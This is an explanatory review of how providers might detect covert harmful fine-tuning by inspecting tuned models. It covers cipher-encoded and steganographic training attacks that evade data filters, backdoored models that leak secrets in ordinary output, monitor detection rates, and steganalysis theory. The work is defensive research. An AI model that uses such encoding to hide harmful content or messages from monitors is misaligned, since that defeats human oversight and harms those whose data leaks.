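# Detecting covert harmful fine-tuning by inspecting the resulting model

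## Covert harmful fine-tuning and why data filters miss it

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, for a particular purpose. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Several technology companies sell this as an online service, usually called a fine-tuning API (application programming interface). The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its original model, called the base model, on them. The customer can then send questions to the copy but never receives the copy itself.

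Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, but a customer who fine-tunes a model on even a few examples of a model obeying such requests can get back one that obeys them. Providers therefore screen the data customers upload. Covert harmful fine-tuning evades this screening by teaching harmful behaviour through data whose harmful content is encoded or otherwise invisible to a reader. Since 2024 researchers have shown several times that this works against commercial services. It is much less clear whether providers can detect such training by inspecting the resulting model.

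### What the customer controls and what the provider holds

OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, the company's default fine-tuning method, describes a job in four steps. The customer writes a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give, then uploads it, starts a job on a base model, and tests the result. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to make the wanted answers more probable. A job needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50. At the end, the customer gets a name for the new model to use in later requests, but the model itself stays on OpenAI's machines.

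Fine-tuning has clear commercial appeal. OpenAI says it allows shorter prompts, which cost less, and can make a small, cheap model good enough at one task. Customers can also train on sensitive data without repeating it in every request.

Apart from the data, the customer controls only a few settings. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to its Foundry platform, lists the base model, the training method, the number of epochs (full passes through the data), the batch size (how many examples go into each update), a multiplier on the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and a random seed. A customer can also fine-tune a model from an earlier job again, so a model may have been trained on more than one file. While a job runs, the customer can monitor how well the model predicts the training answers, but never receives the weights.

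The provider has much more to examine. It has the training file and the weights of both the base model and the tuned copy, so it can subtract one set of weights from the other. It can also run both models on any text and record their activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes the text. Since the customer can use the tuned model only by sending requests to the provider, every later query and answer passes through the provider's systems.

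The size of the change in the weights depends on the fine-tuning method. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's large matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the tuned model uses *W* + *BA* in its place (up to a fixed scaling factor on *BA*). *B* has *d* rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank. For an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix, which has 64 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has 128,000, or one five-hundredth as many. Microsoft uses LoRA for economy, but it also helps an inspector because *BA* contains everything that the customer's data did to that matrix.

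*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) describes a contest between an attacker and a fine-tuning provider. The attacker can upload any dataset and choose settings such as the learning rate, and wants a model that will give harmful answers. The provider can screen the dataset, add safety examples to the training, or monitor the finished model in use. The monitor can be an unmodified model or the tuned model itself, which is riskier because the attacker chose what it learned. The service must stay useful to honest customers, so the provider cannot solve the problem by refusing every job.

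OpenAI, whose API appears in most of the attacks below, is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, those that had not recently used a tuned model lost it on 2 July, and nobody will be able to start a new job after 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a covertly tuned model could remain in use after the service closes. Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere. Microsoft's guide lists several OpenAI models for tuning, including GPT-4.1, and open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Microsoft has also extended training on the older GPT-4o for existing customers, hundreds of whom have used tuned versions of it.

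### Two harms with different victims

Youstra and colleagues describe a setting in which the attacker is the customer. The tuned model refuses a forbidden question in plain English but gives an encoded answer when the same question is encoded. Routine safety tests use plain-language questions, so the model refuses them and passes. The attacker gets a capable model's help with forbidden questions, and the victims are whoever the attacker harms with the answers.

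Fine-tuning can do a different harm by making a model leak secrets, a threat first described in *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025). The attacker trains a model to encode information from its prompt in ordinary-looking output, then publishes it on a model-sharing site as, say, a document summariser. A victim downloads the model and runs it on confidential text. The attacker needs no further access to the model and only has to read what the victim publishes or sends, such as a company report or an email reply. In the paper's experiments, a tuned model with 8 billion weights correctly passed on a 32-bit secret (four letters) in 87% of cases when the secret was new but the question around it was familiar from training. This rose to more than 97% when the attacker could compare three outputs. When the question was also new, the rate for a single output was 56%.

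*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) considers institutions that run models on their own isolated networks and assume this keeps their data from leaking. A model can still leak a secret by encoding it in text that the institution chooses to release. The paper's defender can query the model and inspect its internals but doesn't have the key needed to decode the secret.

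The defender's position therefore differs a great deal between the two cases. A provider has the training file and can filter it, but the victim of a leaking model has probably never seen the training data and so cannot filter it. A model that answers in code misbehaves only when someone addresses it in code, while a leaking model misbehaves during ordinary tasks, whenever the prompt contains a secret. A detector that looks for harmful subject matter may do well on coded requests about weapons, but it would find none in a summary of a sales meeting with a password hidden in it. A test that tries to recover a known secret from the model's internal state has no obvious use against a model that only answers coded requests and leaks nothing. Both situations could arise together if a customer tuned a model through an API and then offered it to other people, but the experiments on leaking used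 open models that the researchers tuned themselves. A detector that works on one of these harms cannot be assumed to work on the other without testing.

### How a filter loses its evidence

A data filter reads training examples and rejects those that look harmful. Usually it is pointwise, meaning it judges each example separately. Youstra and colleagues describe current practice this way: the provider runs a classifier over each example in the file and rejects the whole file if too many are flagged. Attacks get past such a filter by removing evidence of harm from the individual examples, and they differ in how much of it they remove.

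Encrypting harmful training data hides its meaning from a classifier trained to recognise harmful English. Covert malicious fine-tuning, the 2024 attack that opened this line of research, used this method. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it defeated data screening, added safety data, testing after training and filters on the finished model's output, all on GPT-4. Ciphertext looks like gibberish to a person, so a provider could decide to reject it. It is hard to say how many honest customers that would turn away, since they also upload data that looks odd to an outsider, such as protein sequences, machine logs or trade shorthand.

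Harmful text can also be hidden inside innocent text, so that the training example doesn't look strange. In the mildest version, the harmful part stays in plain language and is surrounded by benign text. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, two guardrail models that label text as safe or unsafe. They gave the models a collection of harmful questions and answers, first alone and then embedded in otherwise useful training examples. Both models blocked far fewer of the embedded ones, and a second collection gave the same result. They call this a stress test and do not claim that it evades every detector. That seems right, because the harmful text is still readable, and a filter that scored each example in pieces would presumably catch much of what was missed because of the embedding.

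Their own remedy changes the training rather than the filter. It uses two reference models, one with its safety training intact and one with that training deliberately broken. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a training answer, the method compares the probabilities the two models assign to it. On harmless text the probabilities are roughly equal. On harmful text the broken model assigns the next token a much higher probability than the intact one does, and the method then suppresses learning from that token. It does this by multiplying each token's update by 1 − η. When the broken model's probability is much higher, η is near 1 and the model being trained learns almost nothing from the token. Otherwise η is near −1 and the model learns at the normal rate. This is attractive for plain-language harm because it doesn't require judging the example as a whole, but the reference models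 must be able to read the text. If the harmful part is in a code that neither has learned, it is hard to see why their probabilities would differ.

Steganography goes a step further by hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. Readers can't find the harmful part of the text, even by checking it in small pieces. *Invisible Safety Threat*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, showed that a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI's API could exchange harmful questions and answers inside conversations that looked entirely benign. The paper also reports that the safety classifier Llama Guard rated all the harmful texts safe.

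The last step for an attacker is to use only examples that are harmless on their own. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor, Korbak and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's API to obtain answers to harmful multiple-choice questions, although each training and test sample was harmless. They also evaded a strengthened monitor they had built, which had caught other attacks. Such an attack teaches the model through the set of examples as a whole, not through any single one.

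A better pointwise filter does not solve this problem. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the filter flags example *x*. For a file of *n* examples, the expected number of flags is *f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ). Suppose each example in the malicious file, taken alone, is just as likely to appear in an innocent file. Then the expected number of flags is the same for both files, for any *f*. Making the filter stricter raises both numbers equally, so more of honest customers' data is flagged too. Real attacks will match innocent data only approximately, so the filter may keep a small advantage, but it shrinks as the match improves. Davies and colleagues conclude that research should turn to defences that consider many samples together.

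Judging the whole file avoids the arithmetic problem, but the provider must then look for a pattern without knowing which one. A few thousand sentences contain an enormous number of patterns, and harmless files are full of them too. For example, a company may fine-tune a model specifically to teach it the company's house style, which is itself a pattern.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it. Youstra and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which tuning on as few as ten benign examples left a model complying with harmful requests 80.8% of the time. Some honest customers will therefore end up with less safe models by accident, and anyone who inspects a model will have to distinguish accidental damage from deliberate tampering.

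### How to score a detector

A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious jobs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent jobs that it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which a job is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, and a detector that flags every job detects 100% of attacks. A detection rate therefore means very little without its false positive rate.

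A third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarises a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn malicious case scores higher than a randomly drawn innocent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose three malicious jobs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four innocent ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The malicious job scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.65, the provider catches two of the three attacks and flags no innocent jobs. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one of the four innocent jobs. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks at the very low false positive rates a provider needs.

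Some experiments apply these measures to single queries instead of whole jobs, and the two are easy to confuse.

### The CIFR benchmark and its text-reading monitors

Providers publish little that would let outsiders measure covert harmful fine-tuning on the providers' systems, so researchers recreate it with open models. The Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) is Youstra and colleagues' attempt to do this for coded requests. Its base model is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Because Meta released the model's weights, the researchers can act as both customer and provider. They trained a separate rank-8 LoRA adapter for each fine-tuning job.

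Youstra and colleagues had to use a fairly large model because they could not reproduce the 2024 attack on small ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which reasoned too poorly in cipher to be useful to an attacker. Larger models had a smaller gap between their performance in plain text and in cipher. The team leaves open whether this trend continues in stronger models and on harder tasks. If it does, a current commercial model could learn more harmful versions of the attacks in CIFR.

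The benchmark's innocent fine-tuning jobs imitate what customers actually buy. Six of them tune models on general questions and instructions, on specialist knowledge of proteins and enzymes, or by distillation, which means training on the answers of a stronger model. Another 57 each cover one subject of a standard knowledge test. The harmful jobs are seven successful attacks, each with its own cipher. To confirm that an attack had succeeded, the researchers sent the tuned model encrypted requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, then deciphered the answers and graded how useful they would be to somebody with bad intentions. Two stronger ciphers were dropped because the tuned model could not write harmful answers in them, so an attacker can use only ciphers that the model can learn.

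The researchers hold out three of the seven ciphers for testing. Two are related to ciphers in the training set, and one is from a family not used in training. They also keep the training and test prompts separate. Testing on unseen ciphers matters for detectors that learn from examples, like the activation probe that Youstra and colleagues propose, because a real attacker will not pick a cipher from the defender's collection.

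Two of the comparison monitors only read text. One is OpenAI's moderation tool, a small classifier that scores text for various categories of harm. The other, called the "frontier monitor", is a Claude Sonnet model dated October 2024. Its instructions are to look for encoded or disguised content and to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and they include a few examples of what to catch. All the encrypted test prompts are harmful, so a monitor's accuracy on them equals its detection rate.

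| Test prompts in CIFR | Moderation tool | Frontier monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in five ciphers that produce gibberish | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful, in a first cipher that produces ordinary-looking text | 0% | 45.8% |
| Harmful, in a second cipher that produces ordinary-looking text | 0.2% | 80.7% |
| Plain-text prompts to innocently tuned models (accuracy) | 65.9–99.8% | 83.0–99.7% |

The moderation tool is useless here because it judges meaning, which all of these ciphers hide. Its accuracy on innocently tuned models is also poor, but those test sets contain both ordinary and openly harmful prompts, so the figure combines false alarms with misses and cannot serve as a false positive rate.

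The frontier monitor's perfect scores are harder to interpret. CIFR contains no harmless prompts in cipher, because Youstra and colleagues leave the benign use of a maliciously tuned model undefined. A monitor that flagged every unreadable prompt as unsafe would therefore also score 100% on the five gibberish ciphers. That may be good enough in practice, since a customer's use of a private cipher is a fair reason for the provider to look closer. The monitor also scored 99.6% and 99.7% on the protein models, which suggests that a specialist subject alone does not trigger it. On the two ciphers whose text does not look strange, the detection rate drops to 80.7% and 45.8%. The average over all seven ciphers is still about 90%, but an attacker who can try several will settle on the one the monitor detects least often.

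The monitor is two years old, and a current model given the same instructions might do better. These detection rates are also for single prompts, and a provider needs to catch an attacker only once. If each of ten coded prompts had an independent 45.8% chance of detection, the monitor would catch at least one 99.8% of the time. However, the misses are unlikely to be independent, since all ten prompts would share the cipher that got past the monitor, and false alarms on honest customers also accumulate over many queries. Such a monitor also acts only once the attacker is already using the model. As Youstra and colleagues point out, the seven ciphers don't represent everything an attacker could do, and none of them belongs to the family in which every example is harmless.

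### From the data to the model

Some of these attacks may therefore be impossible to detect from the training data alone. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which rebuilds the 2024 attack with nine ciphers to test a different kind of detector, allows for this possibility because every training example is either benign or encrypted.

Unlike the filter, the tuned model can decode the text. If it couldn't, the attacker would gain nothing, as happened with the two ciphers that Youstra and colleagues had to drop. A leaking model must likewise be able to write its secret into the output in a form that the attacker can recover. Training puts these abilities into the weights, and the model uses them through its activations. An API provider has access to both, but it does not know the encoding, and every fine-tuning job, even a benign one, changes the weights and activations. Detection therefore depends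 on whether the ability to decode leaves a trace that the provider can find without knowing the encoding and can distinguish from the effects of ordinary training.

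## Steganalysis: targeted and universal detectors, capacity and detectability

Steganalysts, who look for hidden messages, have long faced a version of this problem in digital photographs. They don't have the sender's key, and innocent photographs differ from one another far more than a hidden message changes any one of them. Their theory describes the limits of what any detector can achieve, but most of it concerns pixels, so applying it to fine-tuning takes some care.

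The standard setting for steganalysis is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons introduced in 1983. Alice and Bob sit in separate cells and may write to each other, but a warden, Eve, inspects every message and will cut them off if she finds evidence of a plot. Alice therefore hides her message in something ordinary, such as a photograph, which is called a cover beforehand and a stego object afterwards. Eve only has to decide whether there is a hidden message, not read it. Theorists usually assume that she knows Alice's method and lacks only the secret key that Alice shares with Bob. In real cases, however, each side knows very little about the other, according to *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers.

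### Cachin's limit on every detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated Eve's task as a statistical test between two populations, covers and stego objects. The measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an object *x* has probability *P*(*x*) among covers and *Q*(*x*) among stego objects, the divergence is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

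where the sum runs over all possible objects. The ratio shows how much likelier an object is as a cover than as a stego object, and the formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the covers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two populations have the same distribution and positive otherwise.

Suppose each object is a single bit, which equals 1 in 60% of covers and 50% of stego objects. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats. Divergences add over independent elements, so a string of 100 such bits has a divergence of about 2 nats.

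A hiding method is ε-secure if the divergence between covers and stego objects is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Filler, in a dissertation on steganography in digital images, shows how this limits Eve. A detector turns each object into a yes or a no, and no processing of the objects can increase the divergence between the two populations. Let α be the detector's false positive rate and β its miss rate, the share of stego objects it fails to flag. It then answers yes for a share α of covers and a share 1 − β of stego objects. The divergence between these two sets of answers cannot exceed ε, so

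α log(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log((1−α)/β) ≤ ε.

Take ε = 0.1 nats and α = 1%. A detection rate of 12.8% makes the left side 0.01 ln(0.01/0.128) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.872), which is almost exactly 0.1. A test that detected more would break the inequality, so no test with this false positive rate can detect more than about 13% of stego objects. The same calculation for other values of ε gives these ceilings:

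| Divergence ε, in nats | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 1 | 65% |

At zero divergence, Eve can do no better than flag objects at random. If she tolerates no false positives, her detection rate is at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is 9.5% at ε = 0.1.

The inequality covers every possible test, including tests not yet invented or too computationally demanding to run, so it gives Alice a strong guarantee when ε is small. It is much less useful to Eve when ε is large, because it then only allows for the possibility of a good test and doesn't identify one. Calculating ε also requires the distribution of covers, and Ker (2010) notes in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* that statistical models of real covers are very inaccurate. For photographs, the theory is therefore better at describing the problem in general terms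 than at predicting particular detection rates.

### A test for one method and a test for many

Steganalysis uses two main kinds of detector. A targeted detector exploits a weakness of one known hiding method, while a universal (or blind) detector is meant to catch methods it was not tailored to.

The classic target is least significant bit (LSB) replacement, which overwrites the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness with a bit of the message. The change is invisible in most photographs, but Filler describes a statistical flaw. LSB replacement can raise an even brightness by one or lower an odd brightness by one, but never the reverse, so brightness values form closed pairs such as 100 and 101. Suppose 1,000 pixels in a photograph have brightness 100 and 600 have brightness 101. If the message fills the whole image and its bits look random, about 800 pixels will end up at each value.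 The same levelling happens in all 128 pairs, which would be unlikely in an untouched photograph.

To run this test, Eve needs to know the method and that the pairs in innocent photographs are usually unequal. She doesn't need stego images to learn from. But a small variation on the method, which moves the pixel up or down by one at random, breaks the pairing, and Filler calls the result much harder to detect. Targeted tests often fail in this way on methods other than the one they were designed for.

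A universal detector starts from the innocent material. One well-known set of measurements, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, which removes most of the picture and leaves the noise, where messages usually hide. The steganalyst then counts how often each difference follows each pair of preceding differences. Counting only differences from −3 to 3 gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations, and averaging the straight and diagonal directions separately gives 686 numbers per image. A classifier then learns from many images, with and without messages, which patterns in these numbers are associated with hiding. Filler reports that SPAM measurements have helped detect a wide range of hiding methods.

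A classifier trained on stego images from five methods may not catch a sixth. Mallet and colleagues call this problem stego-scheme mismatch and reserve the word "universal" for a detector that generalises to any method. The cipher benchmark CIFR holds out some ciphers from training for the same reason. A steganalyst can avoid the problem by training only on innocent images and flagging whatever does not resemble them. Such a detector requires no knowledge of Alice's method, but it relies entirely on a good sample of innocent images.

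### When the innocent material changes

A detector trained on innocent photographs from one camera can fail on photographs from another, because the two sources have different statistics even when neither contains a message. Steganalysts call this difference cover-source mismatch. Mallet and colleagues cite an experiment in which a change of camera raised a detector's error rate from 15% to the level of random guessing.

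The cause can be very slight. In another case they describe, researchers took images that differed only in random noise and converted them from the camera's raw format with three different programs, using the simplest settings in each. The correlation between two of the numbers that describe the resulting image files was almost opposite from one program to another, though a person comparing the images would have no reason to notice.

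Hiding a message typically shifts an image's statistics much less than a change of source does. A detector trained on one source therefore sets its boundary between innocent and stego images close to that source's innocent images. Many innocent images from other sources can then fall on the wrong side, which gives the detector a very high false positive rate. This does not happen with every detector or every new source. Two detectors that perform equally well on familiar images can differ greatly on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar images does not reveal the problem.

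The problem became widely known in 2010 through a contest called Break Our Steganographic System. The organisers prepared the training images with a single script, but included in the test set some compressed images straight from a camera. Every competitor did much worse on those. Even so, most research kept to one reference collection, according to *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*, and results can change greatly when another is used. Published detection rates for images are therefore best read as rates for a particular collection.

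### The square root law

In most communication, the amount of information a channel can carry, its capacity, grows in proportion to its size, so twice as much paper holds twice as much text. In steganography, the amount that can be hidden safely usually grows more slowly. Ker suspected this after experiments in 2004, conjectured in 2005 that safe capacity grows as the square root of the cover's size, and first proved a version of the conjecture in 2006.

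The simplest proof uses a cover of *n* independent bits. Each is 1 with probability *p*. Alice replaces a share *c* of them with message bits, which are 1 with a different probability *q*. A bit in the stego object is then 1 with probability *p* + *c*(*q* − *p*). Because the bits are independent, the total divergence is *n* times the divergence for one bit. That divergence is zero when *c* is zero and can never be negative, so its curve is flat at that point and at first rises only with the square of *c*. Filler works it out as

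*D* ≈ *n* *c*² (*p* − *q*)² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

To keep *D* below a fixed ε as *n* grows, Alice has to reduce *c* in proportion to 1/√*n*. The number of bits she replaces is *n* times *c*, so it can grow only in proportion to √*n*. If she reduces *c* more slowly, Eve can eventually make both her error rates as small as she likes. If Alice reduces it faster, Eve's best test approaches random guessing.

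Suppose *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.5 and Alice accepts a divergence of 0.1 nats. Under the formula, she can replace 219 bits (2.2%) of a 10,000-bit cover. If the cover is 100 times as long, at 1,000,000 bits, she can replace only 10 times as many, or 2,190 bits (0.22%).

Eve's best test is to count the ones and flag strings with too few. At a 1% false positive rate, it detects about 3% of Alice's messages in the 10,000-bit cover, well under the 13% that Cachin's inequality allows. If Alice also replaced 2.2% of the bits in the larger cover, the divergence would rise to 10 nats and the test would detect about 98% of her messages. Eve does better there because the larger sample lets her measure the same small bias more accurately.

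The law limits the number of changes. Alice can also convey information by choosing which bits to change, so with the best coding her payload can grow as √*n* log *n*, which is still a shrinking share of the cover as *n* grows.

Independent bits are a poor model of a photograph because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. In 2009 Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich proved the square root law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it (a Markov chain). Their proof still assumes that Alice alters each element independently and by the same rule throughout. Experiments on real photographs agree fairly well with the law. For one way of altering JPEG files, the largest payload at a fixed detector error rate grew as the cover size to the power 0.53 or 0.54, compared with the 0.5 that the law predicts.

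More recent work has found that the safe payload grows faster when Alice spreads a message over many photographs and uses her own detector to decide how much each will carry. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes an earlier result in which the safe payload grew as the number of photographs to the power of about 0.85, for up to 16,000 photographs. At that rate, 100 times the photographs would allow about 50 times the payload. The proposed explanation was that detectors hardly respond to hiding in some photographs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since Alice no longer treats every element alike and safety is measured against a particular trained detector instead of the best possible test. When Alice's detector differed from Eve's, the payload generally grew more slowly. The exponent therefore isn't always 0.5 and depends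 on what each side knows about the other.

### Senders who know the cover distribution

The law applies only to imperfect hiding. A sender who knows the exact distribution of covers can, in theory, produce stego objects with the same distribution. The divergence is then zero for a cover of any size, and Eve can only guess. The safe payload grows in proportion to the cover's size, up to the cover's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability. Wang and Moulin (2008) derived formulas for the capacity of such systems in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*.

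Full knowledge of the distribution is sufficient but not always necessary. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure method for any source in which each element depends on a limited number of earlier ones, even when the sender doesn't know the probabilities. Its payload approaches the same maximum as the blocks of covers get longer. However, it is hard to be sure that a real source has this limited memory. Ker asks in his slides how anyone could know that a real system was perfect.

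The sender and the detector can both have imperfect knowledge of the covers. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker distinguishes cases by how much each side knows. Perfect hiding is possible if the sender knows the covers perfectly, while the square root law applies if the detector knows them perfectly and the sender does not. Ker proves a similar law for a detector with imperfect knowledge. This last case is probably the closest to fine-tuning, since a customer cannot see other customers' jobs and the provider has seen only the jobs that have arrived so far.

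### Applying the theory to fine-tuning

Eve's place is now the provider's, but the provider has three different objects to examine.

| Object | Ordinary population | Possible hidden content |
|---|---|---|
| Training file | Files from honest customers | Examples that teach harmful behaviour |
| Outputs | Answers of innocently tuned models to the same prompts | Coded answers, or a secret from the prompt |
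| Weights | Weights after innocent jobs on the same base model | The ability to read and write a code |

The prisoners' problem best fits the model's outputs, because there one person sends a message to another. In the training file, the sender is the customer and the recipient is the model, which runs on the provider's own machines. The provider, in Eve's role, can therefore inspect the model's internals and give it any prompt, but doesn't know which prompt will reveal what it learned.

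Processing data cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. Training turns a file into weights, and running the model turns weights into outputs. So if honest and malicious customers choose their base models and settings in the same way, the weights cannot separate the two populations better than the files do, and the outputs cannot separate them better than the weights do. An ideal reader of the training file would therefore gain nothing from access to the model, because they could train it themselves. Real filters are far from this ideal, especially when they judge examples one at a time. Inspecting the model may still help in practice because the model has already learned the code during training.

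An effective attack also cannot be ε-secure against a provider that has the key. A provider with the attacker's cipher could ask harmful questions in it. If this test caught 99% of the models trained on that cipher and flagged 1% of innocent ones, Cachin's inequality implies that the relative entropy between the two populations would be at least 4.5 nats. Without the cipher, the provider has to allow for every cipher an attacker might have chosen. That can reduce the relative entropy by an amount that is hard to estimate, and it certainly makes the test much harder to run. The attacker's main protection is the difficulty of finding the right test.

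### A broad and poorly known population

A detector should compare a suspect model with other fine-tuned models. The provider has an exact copy of the base model and can see every change from it, but innocent fine-tuning jobs change the model too. The proper cover is therefore not the base model but the model that the same customer would have produced with an honest file, which the provider never sees.

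Innocent jobs vary widely, which makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose covert training raises some score by one point, and that scores among innocent jobs follow a bell curve. If the provider compares only similar jobs and their scores have a standard deviation of half a point, a test with a 1% false positive rate detects about 37% of the malicious jobs. If the provider compares all jobs together and the standard deviation is two points, the same test detects about 3%. Sorting jobs by type before comparing them could therefore greatly improve detection, if the provider can tell each job's type.

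Cover-source mismatch is a serious risk for the same reason. A detector trained on fine-tuning jobs for English customer service may flag an innocent customer who trains on Finnish court records or protein sequences. Most of CIFR's innocent jobs come from a single knowledge test, so good results on CIFR would not establish how a detector behaves on a new kind of customer. A provider can do better than outside researchers because it can train the detector on its own past jobs, though it cannot be certain that all of them were innocent.

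The distinction between targeted and universal detectors applies fairly directly to fine-tuned models. A test for models that answer in one family of ciphers is targeted. A detector that trains only on benign fine-tuning jobs and flags models that look unusual aims to be universal. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, can be built either way. A universal detector is more useful against attackers who invent new codes, but it is also more exposed to mismatch between the jobs it trained on and the ones it inspects.

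### What more queries can add

Eve can examine only the messages that Alice chooses to send, but a provider can query a tuned model as often as it likes. This looks like a large advantage, because divergence adds up over independent observations.

Asking more questions helps only if they elicit the hidden behaviour. If a model leaks secrets in ordinary summaries and each summary contributes 0.001 nats, one summary allows a detection rate of at most 1.5% at a 1% false positive rate. A thousand independent summaries contribute 1 nat, which raises the limit to 65%. Another model might behave differently only when addressed in a private cipher. If its answers to plain English questions have the same distribution as an innocent model's, they contribute nothing, however many are collected.

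Even well-chosen questions have diminishing returns, because all the answers come from one model. More answers show more precisely how that model behaves, but the provider still has to judge whether an innocent fine-tuning job could have produced the same behaviour. Once the provider knows exactly how the model behaves on a set of prompts, repeating them adds nothing. Further evidence has to come from new kinds of prompts, the model's internals, or better knowledge of innocent jobs.

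A provider might also combine weak evidence from many training examples, or from several jobs by the same customer. Ker calls the equivalent for images "pooled steganalysis", in which the steganalyst makes one decision about a whole batch. In 2010, Ker wrote that steganalysts did not yet know good strategies for pooling.

### Unproved assumptions

The square root law suggests that an attacker who teaches the model more, or leaves a trace in a fixed share of a growing file, becomes easier to catch. This may well hold for fine-tuned models, but the proofs do not cover them.

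For a photograph, *n* is the number of pixels, but for a fine-tuning job it could be the number of training examples, answer tokens or weights, and each choice would give a different law. The size of the payload is just as unclear. A 32-bit secret has a definite size, but there is no agreed way to count the bits in an ability to answer harmful questions in code.

The proofs also assume that hiding alters each element independently, by the same rule. Training violates this assumption because each update adjusts many weights together in response to the same examples, and the effect of one example depends on what the model has already learned. The Markov chain proof requires an order in which each element depends mainly on the one before, and weights have no such natural order. A training file fits the assumptions better if its examples are roughly independent, but an attack can encode what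 it teaches in the relations between examples, which an assumption of independence ignores.

Finally, the law applies only if hiding is imperfect. This is a reasonable guess for weights, because the customer of a fine-tuning API never sees them and knows little about other customers' models. It is more doubtful for text output. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a leaking model has access to the distribution of its own covers, which a photographer lacks. Researchers have derived separate bounds for that case.

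## Comparing outputs before and after fine-tuning

The simplest way to inspect a fine-tuned model is to give it and the base model the same text and compare their predictions. At each step, a provider can read the probability each model gives to every possible next token. The KL divergence measures how much the tuned model's probabilities differ from the base model's at that step, and the provider can average it over many steps and prompts.

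Perplexity is a related measure of how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token in the text. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as someone guessing coin tosses. If a tuned model's answers have high perplexity under the base model, the base model would have been unlikely to write them.

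### Drift after innocent fine-tuning

Both measures respond to any change in the model, including the changes customers pay for. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 54.1% on a test before innocent fine-tuning and 52.0% afterwards, but its answers before and after matched only 67.2% of the time. An inspector looking for changed answers would have found that about a third were different, even though nothing was wrong.

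The amount of drift also depends on the text used to measure it. Every successful job should show a large drift on the customer's own training examples, because training makes those answers more probable. Drift on unrelated text is a side effect and varies from job to job. A model that answers coded requests changes most on coded text, which the provider cannot write. The training file contains some coded text, but a large drift on that file is normal for every customer.

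*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets of its other abilities. In a small image-recognition network, the results of different training methods all fell on one curve relating the two. If language models followed such a curve, a provider could use it to judge what drift is normal and look more closely at jobs that lay far from it. However, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more drift went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another. Each correlation rested on only six fine-tuned models, so the question is still open, but providers have no dependable curve to use yet.

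### Two lower bounds for a leaking model

Westphal and colleagues argue that when a model leaks secrets, the drift can be small enough to go unnoticed among innocent changes. Their paper, *Hide and Seek*, proves two lower bounds on this drift in an abstract setting. Someone divides the vocabulary into *n* groups, called buckets, and the secret determines which bucket the next token must come from. The model always writes its most probable token. A choice among *n* equally likely buckets carries log₂ *n* bits, so two buckets carry one bit per token and 1,024 carry ten.

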